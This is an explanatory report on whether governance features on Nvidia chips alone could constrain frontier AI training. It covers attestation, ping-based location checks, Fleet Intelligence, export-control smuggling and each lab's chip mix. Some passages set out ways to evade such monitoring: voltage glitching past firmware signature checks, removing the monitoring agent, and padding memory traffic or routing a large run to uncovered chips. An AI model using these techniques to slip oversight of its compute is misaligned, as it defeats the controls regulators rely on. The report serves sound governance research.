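# Would governance features on Nvidia chips alone constrain frontier AI training?

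## What would it mean to govern AI training through Nvidia's chips alone?

AI developers train and run their models on processors called AI accelerators. Nvidia, an American company, designs the accelerators that provide most of the world's AI computing capacity. Since at least 2023, researchers have proposed building governance features into AI accelerators. These features are functions in the hardware, firmware (a chip's built-in low-level code) or software that let an outside party verify or limit where a chip is or what it does. Most of the proposals cover chips from every leading designer. A narrower version would cover only Nvidia's, on the grounds that one company is easier to persuade or compel than five. How much this would constrain frontier training runs, meaning those at or near the largest amount of computation used so far, depends on what the features do, what "constrain" means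 and who is doing the training.

### What the chips do in training

Training a language model means adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, until the model predicts the next word of its training text well. Peake observes in *AI Chip Architectures* that most of the arithmetic is matrix multiplication, which means multiplying large grids of numbers. The individual multiplications don't depend on one another, so an AI accelerator, a chip with thousands of small arithmetic units, can do them in parallel.

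The size of a training run is measured in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations on decimal numbers it performs. FLOP per second measures a chip's speed. *Quanti calcoli servono per far funzionare l'intelligenza artificiale* (Bhatia, 2026) gives the counts for OpenAI's models. GPT-1 took about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ operations in 2018, and GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ in 2023. GPT-6 Astra, from 2026, took almost 10²⁷, more than fifty million times as many as GPT-1. Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps public databases on AI computing, estimates that training computation for frontier language models has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020.

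A training run of 10²⁷ operations would take one Nvidia H100, a chip released in 2022, about 16,000 years at full speed. The H100 can perform at most about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second on 8-bit numbers, a compact format that the major labs now use widely in training. A hundred thousand H100s, running at 40 per cent of full speed to allow for failures and time spent waiting for data, would need just under five months. Real clusters are of roughly this size. *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived' after OpenAI unveils GPT-6* (Revell, 2026) reports that more than 100,000 Nvidia Grace Blackwell processors are behind GPT-6 Astra, with 400,000 more to come.

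A developer with fewer chips could train for longer, but chips and training methods improve meanwhile, so if the run is long enough, a rival who starts later with better chips and methods finishes first. Epoch AI expects that developers may add chips if this stops runs from getting longer.

The chips also have to work as one machine. Developers divide the model and its training data among them, and the chips exchange results at every step, so slow links leave expensive chips idle. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats both the chips and the connections between them as places to apply rules.

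Comparing chips from different designers requires a common unit. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database of shipments, uses the H100-equivalent (H100e), which is a chip's maximum rate of 8-bit operations divided by that of an H100. The maximum rate of Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times that of an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100e. The unit is based on rated speed and leaves out memory, networking and software quality, any of which can determine how much of that speed a training run gets.

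### Who designs them

Five companies dominate the design of AI accelerators. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, they had shipped roughly 20 million of these chips by the end of 2025, and Nvidia's made up about two-thirds of the total computing capacity.

| Designer | Main AI chips | Where the chips go |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Hopper and Blackwell GPUs | Outside buyers: AI labs, cloud companies, governments |
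| AMD | Instinct | Outside buyers |
| Google | TPU | Mainly Google's own data centres, which also rent out capacity; from 2026 some outside buyers, Anthropic among them |
| Amazon | Trainium, Inferentia | Amazon's own data centres, which also rent out capacity |
| Huawei | Ascend | Mostly buyers in China |

Nvidia and AMD sell merchant chips, which go to outside buyers. Google's and Amazon's have mostly been in-house chips, which the designer keeps or rents out. A merchant chip can pass through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and its designer may not know where it ended up. An in-house chip sits in a building that its designer owns, so a feature that reports its location would give the designer no new information. A feature that reports what the chip is computing would still be informative, at least to a regulator. Google now also sells TPUs to outside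 customers, which makes the distinction between merchant and in-house chips less clear.

Four of the five designers are American, and TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes nearly all of their chips. The fifth, Huawei, is Chinese. US export controls restricted its access to TSMC, and it now builds its Ascend chips through a separate manufacturing chain. Epoch AI has also begun to track Cambricon, a second Chinese designer.

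### Four kinds of governance feature

The simplest kind of feature identifies a chip. The manufacturer places a secret cryptographic key in each chip, which the chip uses to sign a statement of its identity and the state of its software. This is called attestation. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. The technology is common. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, notes that Google remotely checks the chips in its data centres for tampering and that many video games rely on a security chip to catch cheats. Nvidia's recent data-centre chips already support attestation.

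A second kind of feature locates the chip. In ping-based location verification, a server at a known place sends the chip a message and times its signed reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes ten milliseconds or less, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. Using servers in several places narrows the area further. The method needs attestation, because otherwise another chip could answer.

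Workload reporting is harder. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes that firmware occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in a chip's memory, and that the developer keep enough records to show an inspector which training run produced them. In *Part II* of a series on "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees" (flexHEG), Petrie and Aarne (2025) describe a dedicated processor beside the accelerator that could count the FLOP of a run spread over many chips. The developer could then prove the size of the run without handing over the model.

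Features of the fourth kind limit or license what a chip may do. CNAS sketches an operating licence in which a security module on the chip checks for a key that the manufacturer or a regulator renews periodically, and blocks the chip if the key has lapsed. O'Gara and colleagues discuss encrypted links that would cap how many accelerators can join one cluster. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes scattering thousands of small security blocks across the chip, each independently checking for current authorisation, so that an attacker could not defeat the system at a single point.

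The four kinds need quite different levels of security. Petrie and Aarne think evidence of tampering is enough for verifying what happened in the past. A guarantee about future use requires more, because an owner who no longer cares about discovery could cut the mechanism out. Petrie and Aarne would therefore have the enclosure around the chip permanently disable the chip when someone breaks in. Using firmware would be quicker, but it relies on the protection existing chips already have. A well-timed disturbance to a chip's voltage can get unauthorised firmware past the signature check on devices that lack defences against it.

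Petrie and Aarne estimate that it would take one to four years to change all the leading chip designs, then another 2.7 to 3.9 years for the older generation to drop out of frontier work, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years from the day a manufacturer starts in earnest. In *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2025) list verifying location, verifying workloads and enforcing usage limits as separate unsolved problems. They also warn that hardware monitoring could be used to surveil people who use chips for legitimate purposes.

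### Where the proposal came from

The published proposals had two different motives. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, from March 2023, addressed how a government could enforce rules on training at home and how countries could check one another's compliance. Besides snapshots and records, its scheme included monitoring the chip supply chain, because a developer with a large stock of untracked chips could evade the other two measures.

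In a January 2024 report that introduced the concept of "on-chip governance mechanisms", CNAS argued that export controls broad enough to work hurt American chip companies, and that smugglers were evading them anyway. If chips enforced the terms of their own export licences, it argued, the rules could be narrower. The same mechanisms could later help verify international agreements on training. CNAS thought leading firms could achieve adequate hardware security in as little as 18 months, though it might take as long as four years.

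The *Interim Report* by Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (August 2024) returned to international agreements and gave the first outline of flexHEG. ARIA, a British government research agency, later commissioned a fuller version of this work. The report by O'Gara and colleagues grew out of a workshop held in August 2024.

None of these plans was limited to Nvidia. CNAS wanted the mechanisms in all export-controlled data-centre AI chips, and Petrie and Aarne list compatibility with different types of accelerator among their design goals. An Nvidia-only scheme would use the same mechanism but reduce coverage, the share of relevant computing capacity that carries the feature. How much this matters depends on the scheme's goal.

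### Three goals and four actors

One goal is to keep chips from prohibited users. The United States has broadly restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had nonetheless brought the equivalent of between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 chips into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of the country's total AI computing capacity. Features that identify and locate chips serve this goal most directly, and their usefulness depends on how many of the chips that smugglers trade have them.

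Another goal is to make large training runs visible. A US executive order from October 2023, since revoked, required developers to report any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A workload feature would let the government check such reports. But if only Nvidia chips had the feature, a lab could prove exactly what its Nvidia chips had done and still have trained a larger model on TPUs without reporting it.

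The most demanding goal is to limit or stop large training runs, for instance under a cap on computation or an agreed pause. Uncovered chips leave a blind spot, and developers can also use them to carry out the forbidden run.

The people on whom the features would act also differ:

- A cooperating US lab wants to show that it follows the rules. It has little reason to attack the feature, and for its other chips it can offer different evidence. Petrie and Aarne note that within one country a trusted intermediary such as a cloud provider could verify how a customer uses accelerators.
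- A US lab that wants to avoid the features need not break anything. It can buy from AMD or rent from Google and Amazon, all of it legal unless the law says otherwise.
- A lawful foreign buyer, such as a data-centre company in a country that is neither a close ally nor an adversary of the United States, may meet the features as a condition of sale. O'Gara and colleagues see a benefit for such buyers, since reliable location reports could spare their countries from wider export controls. The same system might also let someone abroad switch their chips off.
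- A smuggler takes whatever the grey market offers, has the chip physically in hand and does not expect an inspector.

CNAS distinguishes minimally, covertly and openly adversarial settings, and these actors fall roughly along that scale. Seals that reveal tampering may deter a lab with a known address and a reputation to lose, but they do much less to deter a buyer who is already breaking the law.

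### The claim and the objection

The case for acting through Nvidia alone is that a single company could bring most of the world's AI computing capacity under the features, and its chips already contain much of the necessary security hardware. Nvidia's products are also the ones sold in bulk through resellers, where smuggling happens. The large fleets of other chips in the United States belong mostly to a few big companies, which a government can reach through ordinary regulation. Buyers who wanted to switch from Nvidia would have to rewrite software and find a rival with chips available.

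However, high average coverage does not prevent a frontier run, because a run needs only a small fraction of the world's chips. A single developer could still do one with enough uncovered chips, and Google, which trains its Gemini models on TPUs, already has enough. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that TPU shipments in the third quarter of 2026 alone were equivalent to about 2 million H100s, twenty times the 100,000 that could perform GPT-6 Astra's training computation in five months. The features might also reduce coverage, if buyers who dislike them turn to Nvidia's competitors.

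## What can Nvidia's chips already verify, and what has Nvidia agreed to?

Nvidia's recent data-centre GPUs can already prove which chip they are and which firmware they run, and Nvidia offers software that reports where they are. The chips have no documented way to prove how large a training run was, and Nvidia has ruled out building in a remote off switch. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would make the location software compulsory for neoclouds (newer companies whose main business is renting out AI chips) outside the United States.

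### How a GPU proves what it is

Attestation depends on a secret key, which Nvidia fuses into each GPU's silicon so that the owner cannot change it. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, a company white paper, describe this key as the basis of the chip's identity. On its own the key would prove little, because an owner could load altered firmware and have the chip sign false reports. Secure boot is meant to prevent this. Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot* gives the sequence for Hopper, the generation that includes the H100, and for its successor Blackwell:

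1. When the power comes on, a small security processor inside the GPU starts from read-only code that nobody can rewrite.
2. The host computer's driver passes it the location of the next piece of firmware, with a cryptographic signature.
3. The security processor checks the signature and starts the firmware only if the check succeeds.
4. That firmware checks and starts the larger program that manages the GPU.

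The GPU accepts only firmware that Nvidia has signed, and according to Nertney and Mandakolathur the hardware then blocks changes until the next reset. If Nvidia put a governance feature into the firmware, an owner therefore could not write and run a version without it. The owner could still try to stay on an older signed version, so Nvidia would also have to make the chips reject old versions.

Attestation lets someone else check all this remotely. The verifier sends the GPU a random number. The GPU returns a signed report containing that number and a set of measurements, which are digital fingerprints of its firmware and settings. The verifier then checks that the signature traces back to Nvidia, that the number matches (otherwise the report could be an old one), and that the measurements match the reference values Nvidia publishes for each firmware version. Nvidia runs an online service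 that performs these checks. Verifiers can also run them themselves using Nvidia's software, but they still depend on Nvidia's certificates and reference values.

Nvidia's *GPU Claims*, a reference page for developers, lists every field in the attestation result, including the chip's model, unique identifier, driver and firmware versions, and whether secure boot and the debugging functions are on. None of the fields gives a location, a type of workload or a count of operations. So attestation provides identification, the first of the four kinds of governance feature, and a foundation for the others. To catch a diverted chip, someone also has to keep a record of who is supposed to have it.

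### What confidential computing adds

Confidential computing protects data while a processor is working on it, when the data normally has to be decrypted. Nvidia introduced it on GPUs with Hopper, for customers running sensitive work on computers they don't own. The customer's program runs in a virtual machine whose memory the main processor shields from the computer's owner. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) describes how Nvidia's version extends this protection to the GPU. Data travelling between the two processors is encrypted, and programs written in CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, can start only after the GPU has passed attestation.

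A check that must succeed before the chip will work looks much like the operating licence that CNAS proposed. But this check is part of confidential computing, a mode the operator can leave switched off, and it exists to reassure the customer. To turn it into a licence, Nvidia would have to make the check compulsory and let a regulator, or Nvidia itself, decide whether the chip passes.

Confidential computing could make workload reports more reliable, because a regulator could trust a measurement made inside the chip's protected area more than one made by ordinary software. But the protected area is meant to keep outsiders from seeing the work. The GPUs have performance counters, which tally activity on the chip in hardware, but Nvidia disables them in full confidential mode because an attacker could use them to infer what the chip is doing. A separate development mode leaves them on. The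 dedicated processor that Petrie and Aarne propose in their flexHEG design would avoid this conflict by counting FLOP inside the secure boundary and releasing only a total. Nvidia's documentation describes nothing equivalent.

Scale is another obstacle. In the modes that Nertney and Mandakolathur describe, one protected virtual machine can contain at most eight GPUs, so a run on 100,000 GPUs would need at least 12,500 machines. Each could show that its own GPUs were genuine and running approved firmware, but this would not establish that all the machines were training the same model or that no other machines were involved.

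Nvidia designed the protection to withstand software attacks and basic physical ones, such as a device that taps the connection between processors, but the white paper puts sophisticated physical attacks out of scope. That is reasonable for a bank renting GPUs from a reputable cloud company, but less reassuring for a rule that has to bind the chip's owner, who can take the hardware to a laboratory. The design is also hard for outsiders to scrutinize, and researchers have had to reconstruct much of it from experiments and scattered public documents.

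### How Fleet Intelligence works

Fleet Intelligence is Nvidia's monitoring service for data-centre GPUs. The operator installs a small program, the agent, on each server. The agent sends readings to a cloud service that Nvidia runs, and the operator sees the results on a dashboard. According to Nvidia's developer post introducing the finished service, the agent collects data on power use, temperature, how busy the GPUs are, memory bandwidth, hardware errors, the condition of the links between chips, and driver and firmware versions. Nvidia has published the agent's source code so that customers can see what it sends. The agent can read this data but cannot change how the GPU is set up.

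Most of this is ordinary maintenance data, and Nvidia promoted the service mainly as a way to keep expensive chips running. The data relevant to governance are identity and location combined. To check identity, the agent collects a signed attestation report from each GPU, daily or on request, and sends it to Nvidia's checking service, which returns a pass or a fail.

The service monitors Hopper, Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin generation, but it attests only the last two. A Hopper chip can therefore appear in the inventory without the same cryptographic proof of its identity. This may be a limitation of the service rather than the chips, since Nvidia's *Blackwell Single GPU Attestation Example* describes the procedure for a single GPU as identical on Hopper and Blackwell. If so, Nvidia could perhaps extend attestation to the many Hopper chips already in use without new hardware.

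Nvidia has published less about location. Its developer post explains that operators can group servers by site but doesn't explain how to verify that the servers are there. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the system uses server data and communication delays. When Nvidia first described the feature, the technology site Wccftech reported that it would show which country a chip was operating in.

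All of this depends on a program running on the operator's own computer. The operator can remove it, and the GPU will keep working. Nvidia would then see that a group of chips had stopped reporting, which might mean smuggling, a network fault or an administrator reinstalling the server. The system therefore deters diversion only if somebody responds to missing reports, with an inspection or by refusing to sell the operator more chips.

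### From an optional tool to a condition of sale

Nvidia set out its objections to stronger controls in August 2025, when some American policymakers were calling for ways to disable chips remotely. In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, the company argued that a built-in off switch would be a single point of failure that hackers and hostile governments could exploit. Its main example was the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip that the US government introduced in 1993 with built-in government access. Researchers found flaws in the chip, and the built-in access damaged users' trust. Nvidia considered "optional software features, controlled by the user" acceptable, such as the function that finds a lost phone.

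The argument is strong against any mechanism that lets someone stop a chip remotely, because anyone who stole control of it could shut down chips in hospitals and data centres as well as smuggled ones. It is much weaker against identification and location reports. A thief who obtained those would learn where chips are, which is a real loss of privacy, but could not turn them off.

Fleet Intelligence stayed within this limit. In December 2025 Nvidia announced that it was developing the opt-in service, which customers would install themselves, and repeated that its GPUs had no "hardware tracking technology, kill switches and backdoors". Converge Digest's *NVIDIA’s New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026) reported that the service became generally available in May 2026 for free.

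Fleet Intelligence was optional at first, but Nvidia later began requiring it for some cloud providers. On 6 November 2026 Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, citing Bloomberg, reported that computing providers in Southeast Asia now had to register with Fleet Intelligence to become official Nvidia Cloud Partners. Later that month Nvidia's board set up a committee to oversee export controls. On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require Fleet Intelligence for all non-US neoclouds, so that they could verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency that enforces export controls.

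In the same announcement, Nvidia said it will continue to inspect customers' sites after delivery and is applying new US remote-access rules worldwide. These rules target restricted users who rent chips in third countries instead of buying them. A location check cannot detect this practice because the chip is where it is supposed to be. Nvidia is also hiring a chief compliance officer, who will report to the chief executive and the board, and has set up a team to assess the national security risks of its products and customers.

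Political pressure probably explains much of the timing. Congress was investigating how Nvidia's chips had reached China and considering the Chip Security Act, which would make location verification mandatory. Bloomberg described the programme as a shift from the company's earlier opposition to tighter controls (cited in Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*). Three days after the announcement, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed computers containing Nvidia chips were being smuggled (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Senators also questioned him about sales to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

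Nvidia has kept to its position on hardware. It also argued in 2025 that monitoring should be the customer's choice, but foreign neoclouds that want to buy its chips no longer have that choice. Some of Nvidia's business partners seem willing to accept this. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, interviewed Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at a computer supplier with operations in Malaysia. Rudometkin worried that the new US rules would slow sales to honest customers, but said his company would adopt the tool if it helped those customers get approval.

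It is still unclear how strict the requirement will be. According to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), Nvidia gave no start date, no list of chip models and no penalty for operators that decline. Nvidia also did not say whether BIS would receive the data outside an audit. The requirement does not cover cloud companies in the United States or AI labs that run their own data centres, so most of the developers that could carry out a frontier training run do not have to use Fleet Intelligence.

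Fleet Intelligence still covers only a small share of Nvidia's chips. Nvidia says it covers more than 100,000 GPUs, about as many as a single frontier lab might use for one training run. Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025 Nvidia had sold computing capacity equal to more than 13 million H100s. Nvidia counts chips and Epoch AI counts capacity, so the share depends on how fast the covered GPUs are. It would be about 0.8 per cent if each were equal to one H100, and about 2 per cent if each were two and a half times as fast. Nvidia has also sold many more chips during 2026, so the total is now larger. The new requirement should raise coverage, but Nvidia has not published how many GPUs the foreign neoclouds own.

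### What reporting or limiting a training run would still take

Fleet Intelligence already collects data that could help estimate the size of a training run. Suppose an operator's records show 10,000 H100s running continuously for 100 days. If the chips worked on 8-bit numbers at their maximum rate, about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second each, they could perform about 1.7 × 10²⁶ operations. At 40 per cent of that rate, which is more realistic, the total would be about 7 × 10²⁵. The threshold in the revoked US executive order, 10²⁶ operations, lies between the two. With 16-bit numbers, which an H100 processes half as fast, even the maximum would fall below the threshold. Chip counts and running times can therefore rule out a very large run on those chips, but they cannot show whether a run near the threshold crossed it.

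GPU utilization readings would narrow the range less than one might expect, because they usually measure the share of time in which a GPU was doing anything at all. A chip can be busy all day while doing well under half the arithmetic it could. The performance counters would give a better estimate, but full confidential mode turns them off.

Verifiers also need to distinguish training from other work, and memory readings help somewhat. When a language model generates text for users, the chip repeatedly reads the model's weights from memory, often doing little arithmetic each time, whereas conventional training does a lot of arithmetic for each number it reads. Timing is another clue, because chips that are training one model exchange results at regular intervals. A developer who wants to hide a run could blur these patterns by adding pointless memory traffic or irregular pauses, though this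 would slow the run somewhat. Honest developers can also produce ambiguous patterns, because reinforcement learning, now a large part of training, involves generating a lot of text.

These weaknesses matter less if a lab cooperates. The lab could combine the readings with its own training records, and an inspector could check the two for contradictions. To detect a run that a lab wants to conceal, an inspector would need readings from a part of the chip that the lab does not control, and from all of the lab's chips, including those designed by other companies.

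Limits on training are further away. Current chips contain some of the parts: a security processor that runs before anything else, firmware that only Nvidia can sign, and settings that software can change without a firmware update. Linux kernel documentation lists the configuration of NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection between GPUs, among those settings. Nvidia could in principle write firmware that needs a renewable licence or restricts how many chips connect. This wouldn't require adding a physical kill switch to the silicon, so current chips lack a kill switch because of Nvidia's policy as well as their hardware. But owners of existing chips would have little reason to install such firmware, and Nvidia could pressure them mostly through future sales and support.

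The routes also differ greatly in speed. Nvidia made Fleet Intelligence generally available about five months after announcing it in December 2025, and made it a condition for foreign neoclouds about six months later. A change to signed firmware would need more testing, because a mistake could disable chips worldwide. It could still reach hardware already in data centres, but it wouldn't fix any physical weaknesses in that hardware.

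Newly designed chips could be more secure, with a tamper-resistant enclosure and a processor designed to count FLOP. Petrie and Aarne's range of 3.7 to 7.9 years assumes changes to all the leading designs. If Nvidia acted alone, it could avoid the delay of coordinating with competitors, but it would still have to finish a design, manufacture it and wait for customers to replace their chips. If training compute kept growing fivefold a year, frontier runs would be several hundred times larger after 3.7 years.

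## How much frontier computing runs on Nvidia chips?

Nvidia's chips made up about 65 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, and Google's TPUs about 18 per cent, but the mix varies widely between labs. OpenAI ran almost entirely on Nvidia chips, while Google DeepMind, which had nearly as much capacity, ran mainly on TPUs. A governance feature on Nvidia's chips alone would therefore cover almost all of OpenAI's capacity but a quarter or less of Google DeepMind's.

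### Stock and new sales

Epoch AI's *AI chip production*, a table of quarterly sales, shows Nvidia's share of cumulative AI chip sales since 2022, weighted by chip speed, falling from 100 per cent in early 2022 to 65 per cent. Part of the fall comes from gaps in the early data. The table has no TPU sales before the last quarter of 2022, although Google was already using TPUs, and no AMD, Amazon or Huawei sales before 2024. Nvidia's real share in early 2022 was therefore below 100 per cent, by an unknown amount.

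New sales are a better guide to where the stock is heading. In the first quarter of 2024, when the table first includes all five designers, Nvidia accounted for 62 per cent of new capacity, or slightly more after Epoch AI's later cut to its Amazon figures. During 2025 Nvidia sold roughly 8.5 million H100e out of about 13.5 million from all designers, or a little over 60 per cent. Its share of sales was much the same in both periods, and its share of the stock has been falling slowly towards that level as the early years make up less of the total.

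TPUs made up about a fifth of new capacity in 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, TPU shipments then doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100e, or about 800,000 chips. Sales of all AI chips have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that trend held, TPUs were about 14 per cent of new capacity in the second quarter, 22 per cent in the third and 18 per cent across the two. The combined figure matches Google's share of the stock, so the two quarters don't show a clear shift. The third quarter may also have been unusually good for Google, which had just moved to more powerful chips while Nvidia was between generations. Epoch AI notes that Nvidia had recorded no sales of its new Rubin chips by the end of July.

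### How reliable the sales figures are

Chip companies publish their revenue but seldom say how many chips they sell. For Nvidia, Epoch AI divides revenue by an estimated price for each model, using the company's comments to investors to work out the mix of models sold. This method gives 4.3 million Hopper and 2.5 million Blackwell GPUs shipped outside China by October 2025, while Jensen Huang put the figures at 4 million and 3 million. Because a Blackwell chip counts as about two and a half H100s, the lower Blackwell estimate means Epoch AI may be slightly understating Nvidia's capacity.

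TPUs are harder to count. Epoch AI estimates how much of Broadcom's revenue comes from Google, whose TPU designs Broadcom turns into finished chips. It then divides that amount by a price per chip, which it estimates from manufacturing costs and Broadcom's likely profit margin. Its estimate for the TPUv7 is about $12,000. One research firm estimated $8,000, which would imply 50% more chips for the same revenue.

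Indirect estimates of chip numbers can be far off. In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated that there were 2.5 million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips, based mostly on evidence from data centres and analysts' reports. The next month Amazon announced that it had 1.4 million. Epoch AI also leaves out chips designed by Meta and Microsoft for their own use, and those of Intel and several start-ups. It thinks these make up less than 10 per cent of the world's capacity, so including them would not bring Nvidia's share much below 59 per cent.

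Converting chips to H100e is also approximate, though Epoch AI considers it most accurate for training, where arithmetic speed usually limits performance more than memory does.

### What each lab uses

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates the computing capacity available to five leading developers at the end of 2025, whether they owned it, rented it or received it from a parent company. The totals include capacity used for research, training and inference (running finished models for users). Readers can also use the estimates of each developer's chip fleet to work out roughly how much of it an Nvidia-only feature would cover.

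| Lab | Capacity in millions of H100e (90% range) | Nvidia share | Capacity the feature would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 (1.25–2.19) | Nearly 100% | Close to zero |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 (1.01–2.55) | 25% or less | 1.2 million or more |
| Anthropic | 1.19 (0.84–1.72) | Perhaps 27%, probably no more than 55% | Perhaps 0.9 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 (0.61–1.64) | About 80% | About 0.2 million |
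| SpaceXAI | 0.64 (0.59–0.79) | Nearly 100% | Close to zero |

OpenAI reported 1.9 gigawatts of total computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 0.6 a year earlier. Epoch AI converts this into a chip count by assuming that the chips OpenAI added each year matched the mix Nvidia was selling then. An H100 needs about 1,450 watts, including its share of the server and other computing equipment, so a megawatt runs nearly 700 of them. The main uncertainty is whether OpenAI's figure also includes cooling and other building loads, which would reduce the total to a little over 1 million H100 equivalents. Epoch AI thinks the figure is unlikely to include them, and a separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud spending gives 1.64 million, close to the main estimate.

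This method assumes an Nvidia fleet, so it can't be evidence for one. Better evidence comes from OpenAI's suppliers, chiefly Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, the largest neocloud. Nvidia also says in its annual report that a meaningful amount of its revenue comes from cloud purchases by an unnamed "AI research and deployment company", which is how OpenAI describes itself. OpenAI had agreed to use AMD and Amazon chips and one of its own design, but Epoch AI assumes that none of them had reached a significant scale by the end of 2025. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reports that Broadcom is now shipping OpenAI's own chip.

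**SpaceXAI**, formerly xAI, is the easiest company to estimate because SpaceX has published many of its chip counts. At the end of 2025, its Colossus 1 data centre had 200,000 Hopper and 30,000 Blackwell GPUs, and the first phase of Colossus 2 had another 110,000 Blackwells. These Nvidia chips total 554,000 H100e. Epoch AI adds about 60,000 for other sites and rented capacity, and gives a one-in-three chance that part of Colossus 2's second phase was already running.

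**Google DeepMind**'s figure is much less certain. Epoch AI starts with Google's whole fleet, about 3.73 million H100e of TPUs and 1.23 million H100e of Nvidia chips. It subtracts 30 per cent for chips Google had bought but not yet installed, then assigns 46 per cent of the rest to DeepMind. The 46 per cent is partly guesswork, and the true share could be anywhere from a third to two-thirds. Google has said that about half its machine-learning capacity served its cloud business in 2025, but that half includes business customers' use of DeepMind's Gemini models.

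If DeepMind's chips had the same mix as Google's, a quarter would be Nvidia's. The real share is probably lower, because Google buys some of its Nvidia chips to rent to outside customers. Even at a quarter, DeepMind would have about 1.2 million H100e of TPUs, twelve times what a five-month training run the size of GPT-6 Astra's would need.

The total for **Anthropic** relies on a memo in which OpenAI, a competitor, told its investors that Anthropic had about 1.4 gigawatts. Based on the campuses Amazon built for Anthropic, Epoch AI estimates that Trainium2 chips used 52 per cent of that power. They do less arithmetic per watt than the other chips, so they provided about 45 per cent of the computing capacity. Nvidia chips and TPUs provided the other 55 per cent. Epoch AI doesn't separate the two, because they are about equally efficient and the split makes little difference to the total. If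 the split were even, Nvidia chips would account for about 27 per cent of Anthropic's capacity.

The mix of chips matters a great deal for coverage, however. Epoch AI estimates that Trainium2 accounts for 35 to 70 per cent of Anthropic's power. Nvidia could have provided at most 71 per cent of the capacity at the low end of that range, and 36 per cent at the high end. The total power figure is also hard to square with spending. Anthropic reportedly spent 42 per cent as much as OpenAI on cloud computing in 2025, yet the memo puts its power at about three-quarters of OpenAI's. Cheaper Trainium and TPU capacity may explain some of the gap, or OpenAI may have guessed too high. Anthropic's Nvidia share could have risen since then, because it agreed in May 2026 to rent all of Colossus 1.

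**Meta** owned about 1.84 million H100e of Nvidia chips and 0.46 million of AMD chips. Its AI lab shares them with the systems that choose posts and advertisements for Facebook and Instagram. Epoch AI estimates that the lab uses between 33 and 80 per cent of the running chips, but calls this estimate "pretty rough". It is also unclear who uses the AMD chips, so Nvidia's share of the lab's computing could be anywhere from about two-thirds, if the lab uses all the AMD chips in operation, to nearly 100 per cent, if it uses none.

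### Why the average misleads

Nvidia chips provide about 63 per cent of the five labs' combined computing capacity, almost the same as Nvidia's share of the world's chips, but no single lab is close to that figure on the central estimates. Google DeepMind and Anthropic account for about nine-tenths of the capacity that governance features on Nvidia chips would miss. A rule that applied only to those chips would therefore constrain OpenAI and SpaceXAI while leaving two of their main competitors largely unconstrained.

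The average is also a poor measure of how hard it would be to train a model unobserved. If 65 per cent of the world's capacity had the feature, the equivalent of about 7 million H100s would not, which is enough in principle for seventy simultaneous runs on 100,000 H100s each. Coverage would have to exceed 99.5 per cent before the remainder was too small for even one such run. In practice, a developer would also need the uncovered chips to be in one place, or at least well connected. That rules out many of the scattered chips, but not Google's.

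A lab with a mixed fleet can also choose which chips do which work. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI divided its capacity about equally between inference and research and development in 2025, and most research computing has gone to experiments rather than final training runs. A lab with a similar pattern could serve its users on covered chips and do its largest run on the others. Meta's fleet is 80 per cent Nvidia, but its AMD chips alone have a combined rated speed equal to that of more than 400,000 H100s. The chance of seeing a particular run therefore depends on which chips the lab uses for it, and could be close to zero even with 80 per cent coverage if the lab wants to hide the run.

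Nvidia's percentage share is more useful for goals that depend on how many chips have the feature than for goals that require every large group of chips to have it, but it must be a share of the relevant chips. For smuggling, those are the chips that companies sell, because smugglers can't get the others. Google and Amazon kept their chips through 2025, so Nvidia supplied more than 90 per cent of the computing capacity sold by American designers, and AMD supplied nearly all the rest.

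Nvidia's share is lower in China. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the world's capacity at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled chips. They had legally bought about 0.4 million H100 equivalents from Nvidia and 0.7 million from Huawei, which overtook Nvidia in China after the United States tightened its export controls. Including the median estimate of 0.66 million for smuggled chips raises Nvidia's share to somewhat over half.

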